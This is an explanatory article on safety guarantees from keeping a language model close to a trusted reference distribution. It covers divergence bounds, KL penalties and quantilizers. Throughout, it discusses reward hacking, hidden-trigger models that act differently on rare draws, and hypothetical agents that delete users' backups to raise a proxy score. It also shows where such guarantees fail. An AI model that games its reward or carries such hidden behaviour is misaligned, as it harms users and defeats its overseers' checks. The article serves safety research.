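# Safety guarantees from keeping a model's outputs close to a trusted distribution

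## What it means to keep a model close to a trusted distribution

Keeping a language model close to a trusted distribution can limit how often the model does harm, without the developer first having to specify what the harm would look like. The developer starts from a reference model whose behaviour is acceptably safe and builds a more useful model whose output probabilities may differ from the reference's only by a bounded amount. If the reference model rarely does harm, and the new model makes no output much more likely than the reference does, then the new model rarely does harm too. The title of Cohen, Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper, *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, summarises the principle. It is hard to find a measure of closeness that supports this inference and a reference model that deserves the trust.

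### Outputs and their probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far, and a sampler draws one. The probability of the whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make an output with probability 0.09. For any given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete outputs. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a model viewed this way is called a policy. Here p is the reference model's distribution, π is the distribution of the policy a developer deploys, and y is an output. The notation omits the prompt because it stays fixed.

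Training changes the model's weights, which changes its token probabilities and therefore its output distribution. Selecting among outputs also changes the distribution, even though the weights stay the same. For example, if a program draws ten outputs and returns the one with the highest score, that output follows a different distribution from a single draw. In both cases the developer starts with the distribution p and ends with π, and the same mathematics applies.

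The likelihood ratio π(y)/p(y) measures the shift for a single output y. It is 1 when the two distributions give y the same probability and 5 when the deployed policy makes y five times as likely as the reference does. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the ratio for a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens, and small shifts compound quickly. If a policy gives each of 100 successive tokens 10% more probability than the reference does, the whole passage becomes nearly 14,000 times as likely.

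### An imperfect score and an unknown set of harms

Developers move a model away from the reference to get better outputs, which they nearly always score with a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built one for summaries. They showed human labelers four candidate summaries at a time, collected 60,000 choices of the best one, fitted a reward model to those choices and trained a language model to score well on it. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time on news articles and 71% of the time on Reddit posts. Labelers still preferred its news summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers had judged something other than the quality the researchers wanted, probably because checking for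 copying is a fast way to check for accuracy.

Nothing dangerous happened in that case, but the mechanism is general. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) separates the true reward, which the developer never observes, from the reward model that stands in for it. It measures the gap between them by the average squared error over outputs drawn from the reference. Outputs that the reference almost never gives barely affect this average, but if the reward model overrates them, strong optimisation for the score will find them.

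Some of them may belong to the unsafe set E, the set of outputs that would cause harm. A developer who could list E would simply block it. For part of E no list is possible, and neither is recognition on sight. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give two examples, an image that carries a hidden message and a long program with a planted security flaw. Earlier proofs established that both can be undetectable from the output alone, however capable the inspector. The probabilities can still give such an image away, since it is far likelier under the model that encoded the message than under ordinary models. This is the main attraction of reasoning about distributions: the unsafe set appears in the argument only as a set with some probability under p, and nobody has to know its members. (It is a narrow notion of harm all the same. Kalai and colleagues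 concede that a set of bad outputs leaves out harms to society at large and harms that build up over many interactions.)

### A reference with four outputs

Suppose a user asks for a script that frees disk space, and the reference model has only four possible answers. Each answer gets a proxy reward from 0 to 3 based on how much space it would free. Only the last answer is unsafe. The table compares the reference model with two reweighted policies, one mild and one strong.

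| Output | Proxy reward | Reference p | Mild π | Mild π/p | Strong π | Strong π/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to write a script | 0 | 0.10 | 0.049 | 0.49 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |
| Lists large files and asks before deleting | 1 | 0.50 | 0.406 | 0.81 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| Deletes temporary files | 2 | 0.39 | 0.522 | 1.34 | 0.413 | 1.06 |
| Deletes the user's backups | 3 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 2.21 | 0.578 | 57.8 |

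The average score rises from 1.31 under the reference to 1.52 under the mild policy and 2.57 under the strong one, so anyone looking only at the score would pick the strong policy. The chance of losing the backups rises from 1% under the reference to 2.2% under the mild policy and 58% under the strong one.

The reward model would also have passed a routine check on the reference's outputs. If deleting the backups deserves a 0 and the other three grades are right, the average squared error over those outputs is 0.01 × 9, or 0.09. That looks small on a scale from 0 to 3, but the average over the strong policy's outputs is 5.2.

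The mild policy's risk can be bounded even if no one knows which row is unsafe. No ratio under this policy exceeds 2.21, so no set of outputs can become more than 2.21 times as likely as under the reference (the simplest of the event bounds). If the third row were the dangerous one, because the "temporary" files included something the user needed, the bound would still hold but would be nearly useless, since the reference already does that harm 39% of the time and the mild policy does it 52% of the time. Closeness only limits a policy's risk to some multiple of the reference's risk, so it cannot make an unsafe reference safe.

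### Staying close in training, or at the time of use

A developer can keep π near p during training or at the time of use. In training, the developer adds a penalty for distance from p to the training objective, or limits that distance, which produces a new model that runs like any other. At the time of use, the developer leaves the weights unchanged and applies a sampling rule, which may accept only some of the candidates it draws or blend two models' token probabilities before each draw. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the two approaches as different ways of approximating one target distribution. Their simplest example of a sampling rule is filtering, where a program discards an unacceptable output and draws again.

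The choice matters a good deal for a safety guarantee, because a penalty doesn't cap the distance from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same penalty weight but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different distances. In some experiments they therefore adjusted the weight during training to steer towards a chosen distance. For one task, continuing a story in a cheerful tone, the target was an average log likelihood ratio of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That is a large distance for a continuation of about 24 tokens. An output whose log ratio equals this average is about 22,000 times likelier under π than under p, and individual outputs can have ratios well above the average.

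A sampling rule can enforce a bound on every prompt by construction. It requires extra computation at every use, because it has to evaluate the reference and often has to draw more than one sample, but the developer can change the limit without retraining. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses rejection sampling to cap the likelihood ratio between a safe policy and an optimised one, and moves the cap when the user's tolerance for risk changes.

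### The KL-penalised objective

Most work on training uses KL divergence as the distance: the average, under π, of log(π(y)/p(y)). The developer picks a positive weight β and trains π to maximise

(average of r(y) under π) − β · KL(π‖p),

where r is the proxy reward. The policy that maximises this has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The formula multiplies the reference's probability for y by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The two policies in the table come from this formula with β = 2 and β = 0.25, and are 0.05 and 2.3 nats from the reference, respectively.

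According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, the policy barely leaves the reference when β is very large. As β shrinks towards zero, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the reference can produce. An output with p(y) = 0 keeps probability zero at any β. Real training only approximates the formula. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues knew the reward function and could estimate the optimum. Their policy was well short of it after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

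Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the score were perfect. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) reports a recent case of this collapse in a model trained to describe things so that a listener can pick them out. Without the penalty, the model's reward on validation data rose late in training, but its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and the overall evaluation got worse.

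The penalty exists to prevent this kind of thing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies it by the risk that a policy will exploit errors in the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to keep outputs varied, to keep them in the range where the reward model was valid, and to keep stories coherent and on topic. They did not list bounding rare harms as a goal, and the formula does not by itself provide a strong bound. At every β, two outputs with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under p, a known result that *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) takes as its baseline. If a harmful script scored the same as a harmless one, the optimum would scale both probabilities by the same factor, so the penalty would not make the harmful script less likely relative to the harmless one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but not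 in which direction. The paper studies "hacking", which means producing wrong outputs that an automatic checker accepts. Its analysis guarantees that hacking stays rare only if the reference seldom hacks and the KL divergence is also small.

The reference also has to stay fixed, because staying close to a moving reference only weakly limits how far the model drifts from the original one. Some training schemes periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Each round multiplies in another factor of exp(r(y)/β), so k rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by k, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives. Eight rounds at the mild setting of β = 2 give exactly the strong policy in the table. In that paper's experiments, resets gave a higher true reward than simply lowering β, so the equivalence does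 not capture everything about training.

Some training methods do not keep the model close to its starting point. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the KL-regularized objective can be used whether the score comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers, but developers of reasoning models have found it less useful. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models that reason at length before answering, drops the KL term on the grounds that these models move far from their starting point anyway and the restriction is unnecessary. It scores answers with a correctness rule instead of a learned reward model, which removes one source of error. The method became popular, and *FIPO* (2026) still uses it as the main baseline. A model trained this way inherits no bound from its starting model unless someone adds a sampling rule afterwards.

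### Where the idea came from

The mathematics was first developed to make learning stable. In 2002 Kakade and Langford showed that mixing a little of a new policy into an old one puts a lower bound on the change in performance. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to policies in general and turned it into a practical algorithm that limits the KL divergence between each policy and the next. The aim was steady progress on tasks such as simulated walking, and the reference policy changed with every update. Also in 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a fixed reference distribution for safety. Her quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* introduces, picks at random from the top-ranked fraction of a trusted distribution's actions. From 2017, Jaques and colleagues penalised KL divergence from a pretrained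 model, and in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues used the same penalty when training from human preferences. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applied the idea to copyright. It defined near access-freeness, which requires a model to stay within a set number of bits of one that never saw a given copyrighted work. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues adapted that technique to the case where several models are available and nobody knows which are safe, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposed a modified version within weeks. In 2026 *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues) kept a strong model within a divergence budget of a safer one, token by token, and Prinster and colleagues used data on the safe policy's behaviour to calculate how large a ratio cap a user's risk tolerance allows.

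## How each divergence limits the chance of harm

In the disk-space example, the mild policy's guarantee came from its largest likelihood ratio, 2.21. Most methods limit some average of the ratios instead, and the choice of average largely decides what a developer can promise about rare harms. Write L(y) for the likelihood ratio π(y)/p(y). The deployed policy's chance of harm is then an average under the reference:

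π(E) = average under p of L(y)·1_E(y),

where 1_E(y) is 1 if y belongs to E and 0 otherwise. Every event bound combines this identity with one further fact about L.

### The largest ratio

Max-divergence, written D∞(π‖p), is the logarithm of the largest value of L. If that value is B, then π(y) ≤ B·p(y) for every output. Adding up over the outputs in E gives

π(E) ≤ B·p(E), with B = exp(D∞).

Vyas and colleagues prove the same lemma with logarithms to base 2, so a limit of k bits means an outcome's probability can grow by at most a factor of 2^k. One bit is 0.69 nats. The inequality predates its use on language models and is the core of differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's record can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. In *Rényi Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2017) describes a "bad outcomes" interpretation, in which someone deciding whether to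 contribute her data may label any outputs as bad, and her decision changes their total probability by at most a fixed factor.

No better bound is possible from B alone. A policy reaches the bound if it makes every output in E exactly B times as likely and scales all other outputs down to compensate, which is possible when B·p(E) is at most 1. A ratio cap also limits the other common measures, as Prinster and colleagues point out. KL divergence is at most ln B, chi-squared divergence at most B − 1 and total variation at most 1 − 1/B. Limiting these measures doesn't cap the ratio in return, because a policy can have a small average divergence and still make one output enormously more likely.

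### Averages of powers of the ratio

Chi-squared divergence is the average of L² under p, minus one. Since L averages to 1 under p, this is the variance of L. For the event bound, write the change in the chance of harm as

π(E) − p(E) = average under p of (L(y) − 1)·(1_E(y) − p(E)).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of the first factor is χ², and that of the second is p(E)(1 − p(E)), so

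π(E) ≤ p(E) + √(χ²·p(E)·(1 − p(E))).

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) applies this bound to a system that first discards outputs a learned safety filter rejects and then selects among the rest. The reference is the distribution of outputs that pass the filter, and E is the set of those that are unsafe. If 1% of passing outputs are unsafe and χ² is 1, selection can raise the unsafe share to at most 11%. Limiting χ² limits how much selection can increase the unsafe share, but it doesn't lower the original 1%.

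Rényi divergence generalises this to other powers. For any order α above 1,

D_α(π‖p) = (1/(α − 1))·ln(average under p of L^α).

At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). As α falls towards 1 it becomes KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes max-divergence. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) derives the event bound by the usual route. Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy–Schwarz to other powers, limits the average of L·1_E by (average of L^α)^(1/α) times p(E)^((α−1)/α). Substituting the definition of D_α gives

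π(E) ≤ (exp(D_α)·p(E))^((α−1)/α).

*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) gives the same inequality as a lower limit on the reference's probability. It also extends the inequality to infinite order, where the exponent becomes 1 and the result is the ratio-cap bound.

The exponent determines how much of the reference's safety the policy keeps. At a fixed budget and order 2, the bound scales with the square root of p(E), so a harm with probability 10⁻¹² under the reference could have a probability of around 10⁻⁶ under the policy. At order 10, the exponent is 9/10, and the same harm could have a probability of around 10⁻¹¹. As the order approaches 1, the exponent falls to 0 and the bound rises to 1, so KL divergence, which is the order-1 limit, needs a different argument.

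### KL divergence and total variation

The event bound for KL divergence, the average of ln L under π, rests on the data-processing inequality: transforming the outputs can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. Replace each output with the answer to one yes-or-no question, whether it belongs to E. The answer is "yes" with probability π(E) under one distribution and p(E) under the other, and the divergence between these two biased coins cannot exceed the original KL budget K:

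π(E)·ln(π(E)/p(E)) + (1 − π(E))·ln((1 − π(E))/(1 − p(E))) ≤ K.

A few lines of code can find the largest π(E) that satisfies this. For a formula, note that x·ln x + (1 − x)·ln(1 − x) never falls below −ln 2, and that the remaining term involving 1 − p(E) is never negative. Dropping that term leaves π(E)·ln(1/p(E)) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

π(E) ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p(E)).

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) obtain this bound in *Fano's inequality for random variables* as one of a family of results about errors in choosing between hypotheses. The bound depends on the reference's probability of harm only through a logarithm, so making harm a thousand times rarer under the reference adds only about 6.9 to the denominator.

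Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, yields its bound by definition: π(E) ≤ p(E) + TV. Pinsker's inequality connects it to KL, since TV is at most √(KL/2). Hence

π(E) ≤ p(E) + √(K/2).

The added term doesn't shrink as the harm becomes rarer. To guarantee with this bound that a model's unsafe rate will rise by less than one percentage point, a developer needs a KL divergence below 0.0002 nats. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a refined version that replaces √(K/2) with √(K/ln(1/p(E))) whenever ln(1/p(E)) exceeds 2.

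### One nat and a one-in-a-million harm

The next table shows each measure with a budget of one nat, at two levels of risk under the reference. For chi-squared divergence, a budget of one nat means the Rényi divergence of order 2 equals 1, so χ² = e − 1, or about 1.72.

| Limit of one nat on | Bound on π(E) when p(E) = 10⁻⁶ | Bound on π(E) when p(E) = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence (B = 2.72) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |
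| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Chi-squared divergence (χ² = 1.72) | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL divergence, solved exactly | 0.095 | 0.043 |
| KL divergence, logarithmic formula | 0.12 | 0.061 |
| KL divergence, refined Pinsker | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| KL divergence, ordinary Pinsker | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The four KL rows describe the same constraint, but the last three give looser bounds because their formulas are simpler. The exact KL bound cannot be improved because some policy reaches it. A policy that makes all of E about 95,000 times as likely, and everything else about 10% less likely, has a KL divergence of one nat and does harm 9.5% of the time. Policies of the same form reach the max-divergence and chi-squared bounds by making E 2.7 and about 1,300 times as likely, respectively.

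The KL figure is so large because KL divergence is an average, which lets a policy use its whole budget on one rare event while barely changing the probabilities of other outputs. Suppose a policy only gives outputs from E, in the same relative proportions as the reference. Each output is then 1/p(E) times as likely as under the reference, so the policy's divergence from the reference is exactly ln(1/p(E)), a fact that *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) uses to interpret its bounds. For a one-in-a-million event, that is 13.8 nats. Now suppose a second policy does this one time in fourteen and follows the reference the rest of the time. Because KL divergence is convex, the second policy's divergence is at most one fourteenth of 13.8 nats, which is within the budget.

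Limits on the other divergences exclude this mixture. It makes outputs in E about 71,000 times as likely as the reference does, so its max-divergence is 11.2 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is about 5,100, far above the limit of 1.72. The chi-squared divergence is so much larger than the KL divergence because each output y adds π(y)·L(y) to the average of L², but only π(y)·ln L(y) to the KL divergence.

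The guarantee weakens quickly as the KL budget grows. At 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful story continuations, the exact bound for the one-in-a-million harm is 76%, and at 13.8 nats it reaches 100%. To guarantee π(E) below 1% with a budget of one nat, a developer needs a reference whose own chance of harm is about 10⁻⁴⁶, a figure no test could establish.

One reason to use KL divergence instead of a ratio cap is that the cap has to hold for every output, so a single harmless output with a high ratio breaks it. Vyas and colleagues concede that max-divergence may be too strict in some applications and rule out models that are arguably still safe. He and colleagues mainly limit KL divergence, though they prove that their method's guarantee carries over to max-divergence. KL also works well for common events. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds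 on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, explain that it gives tight bounds on ordinary probabilities and averages, while rare events need the Rényi family because relative error is what matters for them.

### When KL behaves almost like a ratio cap

Vyas and colleagues recover most of the strength of a ratio cap from a KL budget by adding an assumption. They call the log-ratio (ε, δ)-concentrated if a draw from π has a log-ratio outside (1 ± ε) times the average with probability at most δ. Their lemma, converted to nats, is

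π(E) ≤ exp((1 + ε)·K)·p(E) + δ.

To see why, we can split E into two parts. In the first, the log-ratio is at most (1 + ε)·K, so the ratio cap argument applies with B = exp((1 + ε)·K). The policy gives the second part a total probability of at most δ, whatever its ratios are. With K = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the probability of the one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, far below the 9.5% that KL alone allows.

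A filter is the ideal case. If it rejects half of the reference's drafts and returns the first one that passes, every output it can return is exactly twice as likely as under the reference. The log-ratio is therefore constant at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so KL and max-divergence are equal, and ε and δ are both zero.

The worst-case policy from the table is at the opposite extreme, with a log-ratio of 11.5 on the 9.5% of draws that are harmful and −0.1 on the rest. The average is one nat, but no draw is close to it, and no useful pair of ε and δ describes the policy. The assumption therefore excludes models that behave like the reference on nearly every draw and very differently on a few. This is a problem for a safety argument because a model with a hidden trigger, or one that has found a rare error in its reward model, could behave this way. Long outputs give some reason for optimism, since their log-ratio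 is a sum over many tokens and such sums often concentrate. But the sum may not concentrate if one early token commits the model to a different course.

A developer can test the assumption without having to recognise harm, because the test uses only the two models' probabilities for each sampled output, but it takes many samples. With a known average, around three million draws for a single prompt, all inside the range, would support δ ≤ 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. A test with 3,000 draws supports only δ ≤ 10⁻³, so the bound cannot fall below 10⁻³, however safe the reference is.

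Vyas and colleagues compare the extra δ to a similar term in a relaxed form of differential privacy, and Mironov's objection to that term applies here too. A failure probability of δ may mean that the ratio occasionally goes a little over the limit, or that it is occasionally unbounded, and a single pair of values for the limit and δ cannot distinguish the two cases. A Rényi bound can distinguish them, because very large ratios raise the average of L^α. But the Rényi bound has to be established separately, since KL divergence can be finite while the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1, as Mironov notes.

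### From events to costs of any size

Harm often comes in degrees. Let c(y) be a non-negative cost, such as the number of minutes a user spends repairing what a script did. Prinster and colleagues use the fact that the policy's average cost equals the reference's average of L(y)·c(y). If L never exceeds B, it follows at once that

average cost under π ≤ B × average cost under p.

The cost can be unbounded, and its distribution can have any shape, as long as the reference's average is finite.

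Every bound on the probability of an event also holds for the average cost, provided costs lie between 0 and 1. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove this by turning the cost into an event. After drawing an output, they draw a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and count the result as harmful if the number is no greater than the cost. The probability of that event is the average cost, and the extra random number doesn't change the divergence between the two policies.

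Larger costs require assumptions about the reference. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument works for any cost with a finite second moment, meaning that the average of c² under p is finite:

average of c under π ≤ average of c under p + √(χ² × variance of c under p).

KL divergence requires much more. Atar and colleagues start from a standard duality between KL divergence and exponential averages, which implies that for every t > 0

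average of c under π ≤ (K + ln(average under p of exp(t·c)))/t.

This helps only if the exponential average is finite for some t, so very large costs must be exponentially rare under the reference. For heavier-tailed costs, a KL budget, however small, doesn't limit the average cost. The formula also applies to events. Setting c = 1_E and t = ln(1/p(E)) gives the logarithmic bound again, with ln 2 improved to ln(2 − p(E)).

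The duality gives a simpler result if the cost is sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The precise condition, with a scale σ, is that the average under p of exp(t·(c − average of c)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. The increase in average cost is then at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing the best t, √(2K)/σ, gives

increase in average cost ≤ √(2σ²K).

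Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this bound for rewards, where it limits how much a policy can improve. The bound explains why earlier experiments found that reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh argues that a better training algorithm cannot beat the limit, because the limit depends only on how the reward is distributed under the reference. A version for bounded rewards follows from Pinsker's inequality, but most reward models produce unbounded rewards.

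The KL bound works fairly well for everyday harms. Suppose users spend an average of 10 minutes repairing the reference's scripts, with σ = 5 minutes. One nat of KL divergence allows at most 7.1 extra minutes, for a total of 17.1. The ratio-cap formula with B = 2.72 allows a total of 27.2 minutes, but a policy that satisfies this cap also has a KL divergence of at most one nat, so the 17.1-minute limit applies to it too. The large gap in the table is specific to rare harms.

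### The direction of KL, and outputs outside the reference

KL divergence is not symmetric, and all the KL bounds above use KL(π‖p), which machine learning researchers call the reverse KL. It averages the log-ratio over the deployed policy's outputs, so it is large when π often does things that p rarely does. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training programs estimate it by sampling tokens from the model in training and looking up the reference model's probabilities for them. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) confirms that most practical implementations use this direction.

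The forward direction, KL(p‖π), averages over the reference's outputs, so it is large when π rarely produces something the reference produces often. This makes it suitable for training one model to imitate another, but it is a poor safety limit. A policy can move 63% of its probability to the one-in-a-million harm, scale everything else down evenly, and stay within one nat of forward KL. The same is true of a harm the reference never produces, because the divergence comes almost entirely from lowering the probability of the reference's usual outputs.

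This points to a more general test for any measure of closeness, which is how heavily it penalises outputs that p never gives. KL, chi-squared divergence and total variation are all f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average under p of f(L), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For outputs that p never gives, L is infinite, and the definition in Gerchinovitz and colleagues' paper adds the policy's probability of giving such outputs multiplied by the slope that f approaches at large values. That slope is infinite for reverse KL and chi-squared divergence, 1/2 for total variation and zero for forward KL. Limiting total variation therefore puts only a finite penalty on these outputs, and limiting forward KL puts no direct penalty on them.

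Reverse KL, chi-squared and any Rényi divergence of order above 1 become infinite if π gives any probability, however small, to outputs outside the reference's support (the outputs to which p gives a positive probability). The guarantee is then void. A finite budget therefore ensures that if p(E) is exactly zero, π(E) is zero too.

Language models rarely meet that condition. He and colleagues assume that their two models have the same support, which the usual final layer ensures by giving every token a positive probability. A KL budget can still allow a policy to produce outputs that the reference almost never would. If an output has a reference probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, a policy could produce it one time in 500 with a KL divergence of at most one nat. A one-nat ratio cap would limit the same output's probability to 2.72 × e⁻⁵⁰⁰.

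Many systems discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which can remove outputs from the support. Suppose the developer measures p(E) with those tokens removed but deploys a policy that can still produce them. The measured risk is then for the truncated reference, not the one used in the bound, and the policy's divergence from the truncated reference is infinite.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, describe a related mismatch in their own training runs. They trained a small reasoning model to be safer and, for comparison, also used a standard reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty. The program sampled outputs from a sharpened distribution with the unlikely tokens cut off, but calculated the KL term from the model's unmodified probabilities, so the logged figure was not an unbiased estimate of the divergence.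 Training also used a system prompt that asked the model to refuse harmful requests, while testing removed it, as users of an open model might. Pinsker's inequality would turn a small average KL divergence into a limit on the change in the unsafe rate, but only for the prompts and context in which the divergence was measured. Latif and colleagues conclude that the small values logged during training set no limit on the unsafe rate in chat without that system prompt.

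## Quantilizers: sampling from the top fraction of a trusted distribution

A cap on the likelihood ratio protects against rare harms better than a limit on KL divergence does. A quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward of all policies that respect a given cap. It samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of the reference distribution. Jessica Taylor posted the result in September 2015, according to LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, and presented the full paper the next year at AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. MIRI describes the method as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one.

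### How a quantilizer chooses

The developer picks a fraction q between 0 and 1. For each prompt, the quantilizer then takes three steps:

1. Rank the possible outputs by proxy reward, from highest to lowest.
2. Go down the list, adding up the outputs' probabilities under p, until the total reaches q. If the last output would take the total past q, keep only as much of its probability as fits.
3. Discard everything further down, divide the kept probabilities by q so that they sum to one, and draw an output.

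Every output above the cut-off has probability p(y)/q, the output at the cut-off has at most that, and outputs below it have probability 0. No likelihood ratio exceeds 1/q, so a quantilizer has a ratio cap of B = 1/q by construction. When q = 1, the quantilizer is the reference model, and as q shrinks towards 0, it picks the highest-scoring output that the reference can produce.

Nobody can list all the possible outputs of a language model, but a program can estimate the cut-off score from a sample of the reference's outputs and then keep drawing until an output reaches it. That takes 1/q draws on average. (Best-of-n is a simpler approximation.)

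Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut its cloud-computing bill, and the reference policy imitates the company's more careful engineers. The agent can take ten possible actions, and the proxy reward is the monthly saving in thousands of dollars. The table shows two quantilizers and, for comparison, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β at about 4.5.

| Action | Saving | Reference p | π for q = 0.3 | π for q = 0.1 | π under KL penalty |
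|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the backups | 20 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 0.173 |
| Moves to a cheaper provider | 12 | 0.04 | 0.133 | 0.40 | 0.119 |
| Shuts down the test servers | 10 | 0.05 | 0.167 | 0.50 | 0.096 |
| Signs up for a three-year discount | 9 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.154 |
| Removes duplicate data | 8 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.124 |
| Moves old files to slower storage | 6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.080 |
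| Runs fewer servers at night | 5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Compresses the logs | 4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.077 |
| Closes unused accounts | 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Writes a report and changes nothing | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |

The 0.3-quantilizer and the KL-penalised policy both save 9.6 on average, against 5.1 for the reference. The KL-penalised policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.56 nats, less than half the quantilizer's 1.20, but it deletes the backups 17% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the quantilizer. This is because the KL penalty lets the probability of the top-scoring action grow by the largest factor, while the quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above the cut-off by the same factor.

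### The guarantee and the assumption behind it

Let c(y) be the hidden cost of an output, meaning the amount by which the proxy reward overstates its true value. Nobody needs to know which outputs have hidden costs. The bound on average cost for any ratio cap applies here with B = 1/q:

average of c under π ≤ (1/q) × average of c under p.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the reference's expected hidden cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

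The proof multiplies both sides of π(y) ≤ p(y)/q by c(y) and sums over all outputs, which works only if no hidden cost is negative. A negative cost is a hidden benefit, and a quantilizer may drop the outputs that have one. Suppose deleting the backups has a hidden cost of 150, and closing unused accounts has a hidden benefit of 10 because it removes a security risk. The reference's average hidden cost is then 0.01 × 150 − 0.15 × 10 = 0, so the formula would give an upper bound of zero on the quantilizer's average hidden cost. But the 0.3-quantilizer never closes the accounts, and its average hidden cost is 5 because it sometimes deletes the backups.

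This can matter outside toy examples. MIRI reports that Taylor showed quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If small everyday choices have large consequences that roughly cancel out across the reference distribution, a quantilizer can keep the bad consequences without the good ones that offset them.

### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

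Suppose the developer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the reference distribution is k. Then, by the optimality theorem, the policy with the best worst-case result is a quantilizer for some value of q.

First, take any policy π and find the output y* with the largest likelihood ratio, B. The hidden cost could all lie on that one output, with c(y*) = k/p(y*). This fits everything the developer knows, because the average under p is p(y*)·k/p(y*) = k. Under π, the average is π(y*)·k/p(y*), which is B·k. So the most that any policy can guarantee is

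average of r under π − B·k.

Second, among policies with no ratio above B, the quantilizer with q = 1/B has the highest average proxy reward. To maximize that average, a policy should give the top-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, B·p(y), then do the same for each next-highest output until the probability runs out, which is how the quantilizer assigns probability.

In the example, let k = 0.5, which is the reference's average hidden cost if deleting the backups has a hidden cost of 50 and no other action has one. All amounts are in thousands of dollars a month.

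| q | Average saving | Chance of deleting the backups | Worst-case hidden cost | Guaranteed net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the reference) | 5.1 | 1% | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2% | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.6 | 3.3% | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 11.8 | 10% | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 20% | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 20.0 | 100% | 50.0 | −30.0 |

The best choice is q = 0.3, which one can find by extending the list for as long as the next output's score is higher than the current guarantee. At q = 0.3 the next action saves 6, which is less than the guaranteed 7.9, so including it would lower the guarantee. The KL-penalised policy has a largest ratio of 17.3, so its guarantee is only about 0.9. If the best guarantee were below zero, the agent should do nothing.

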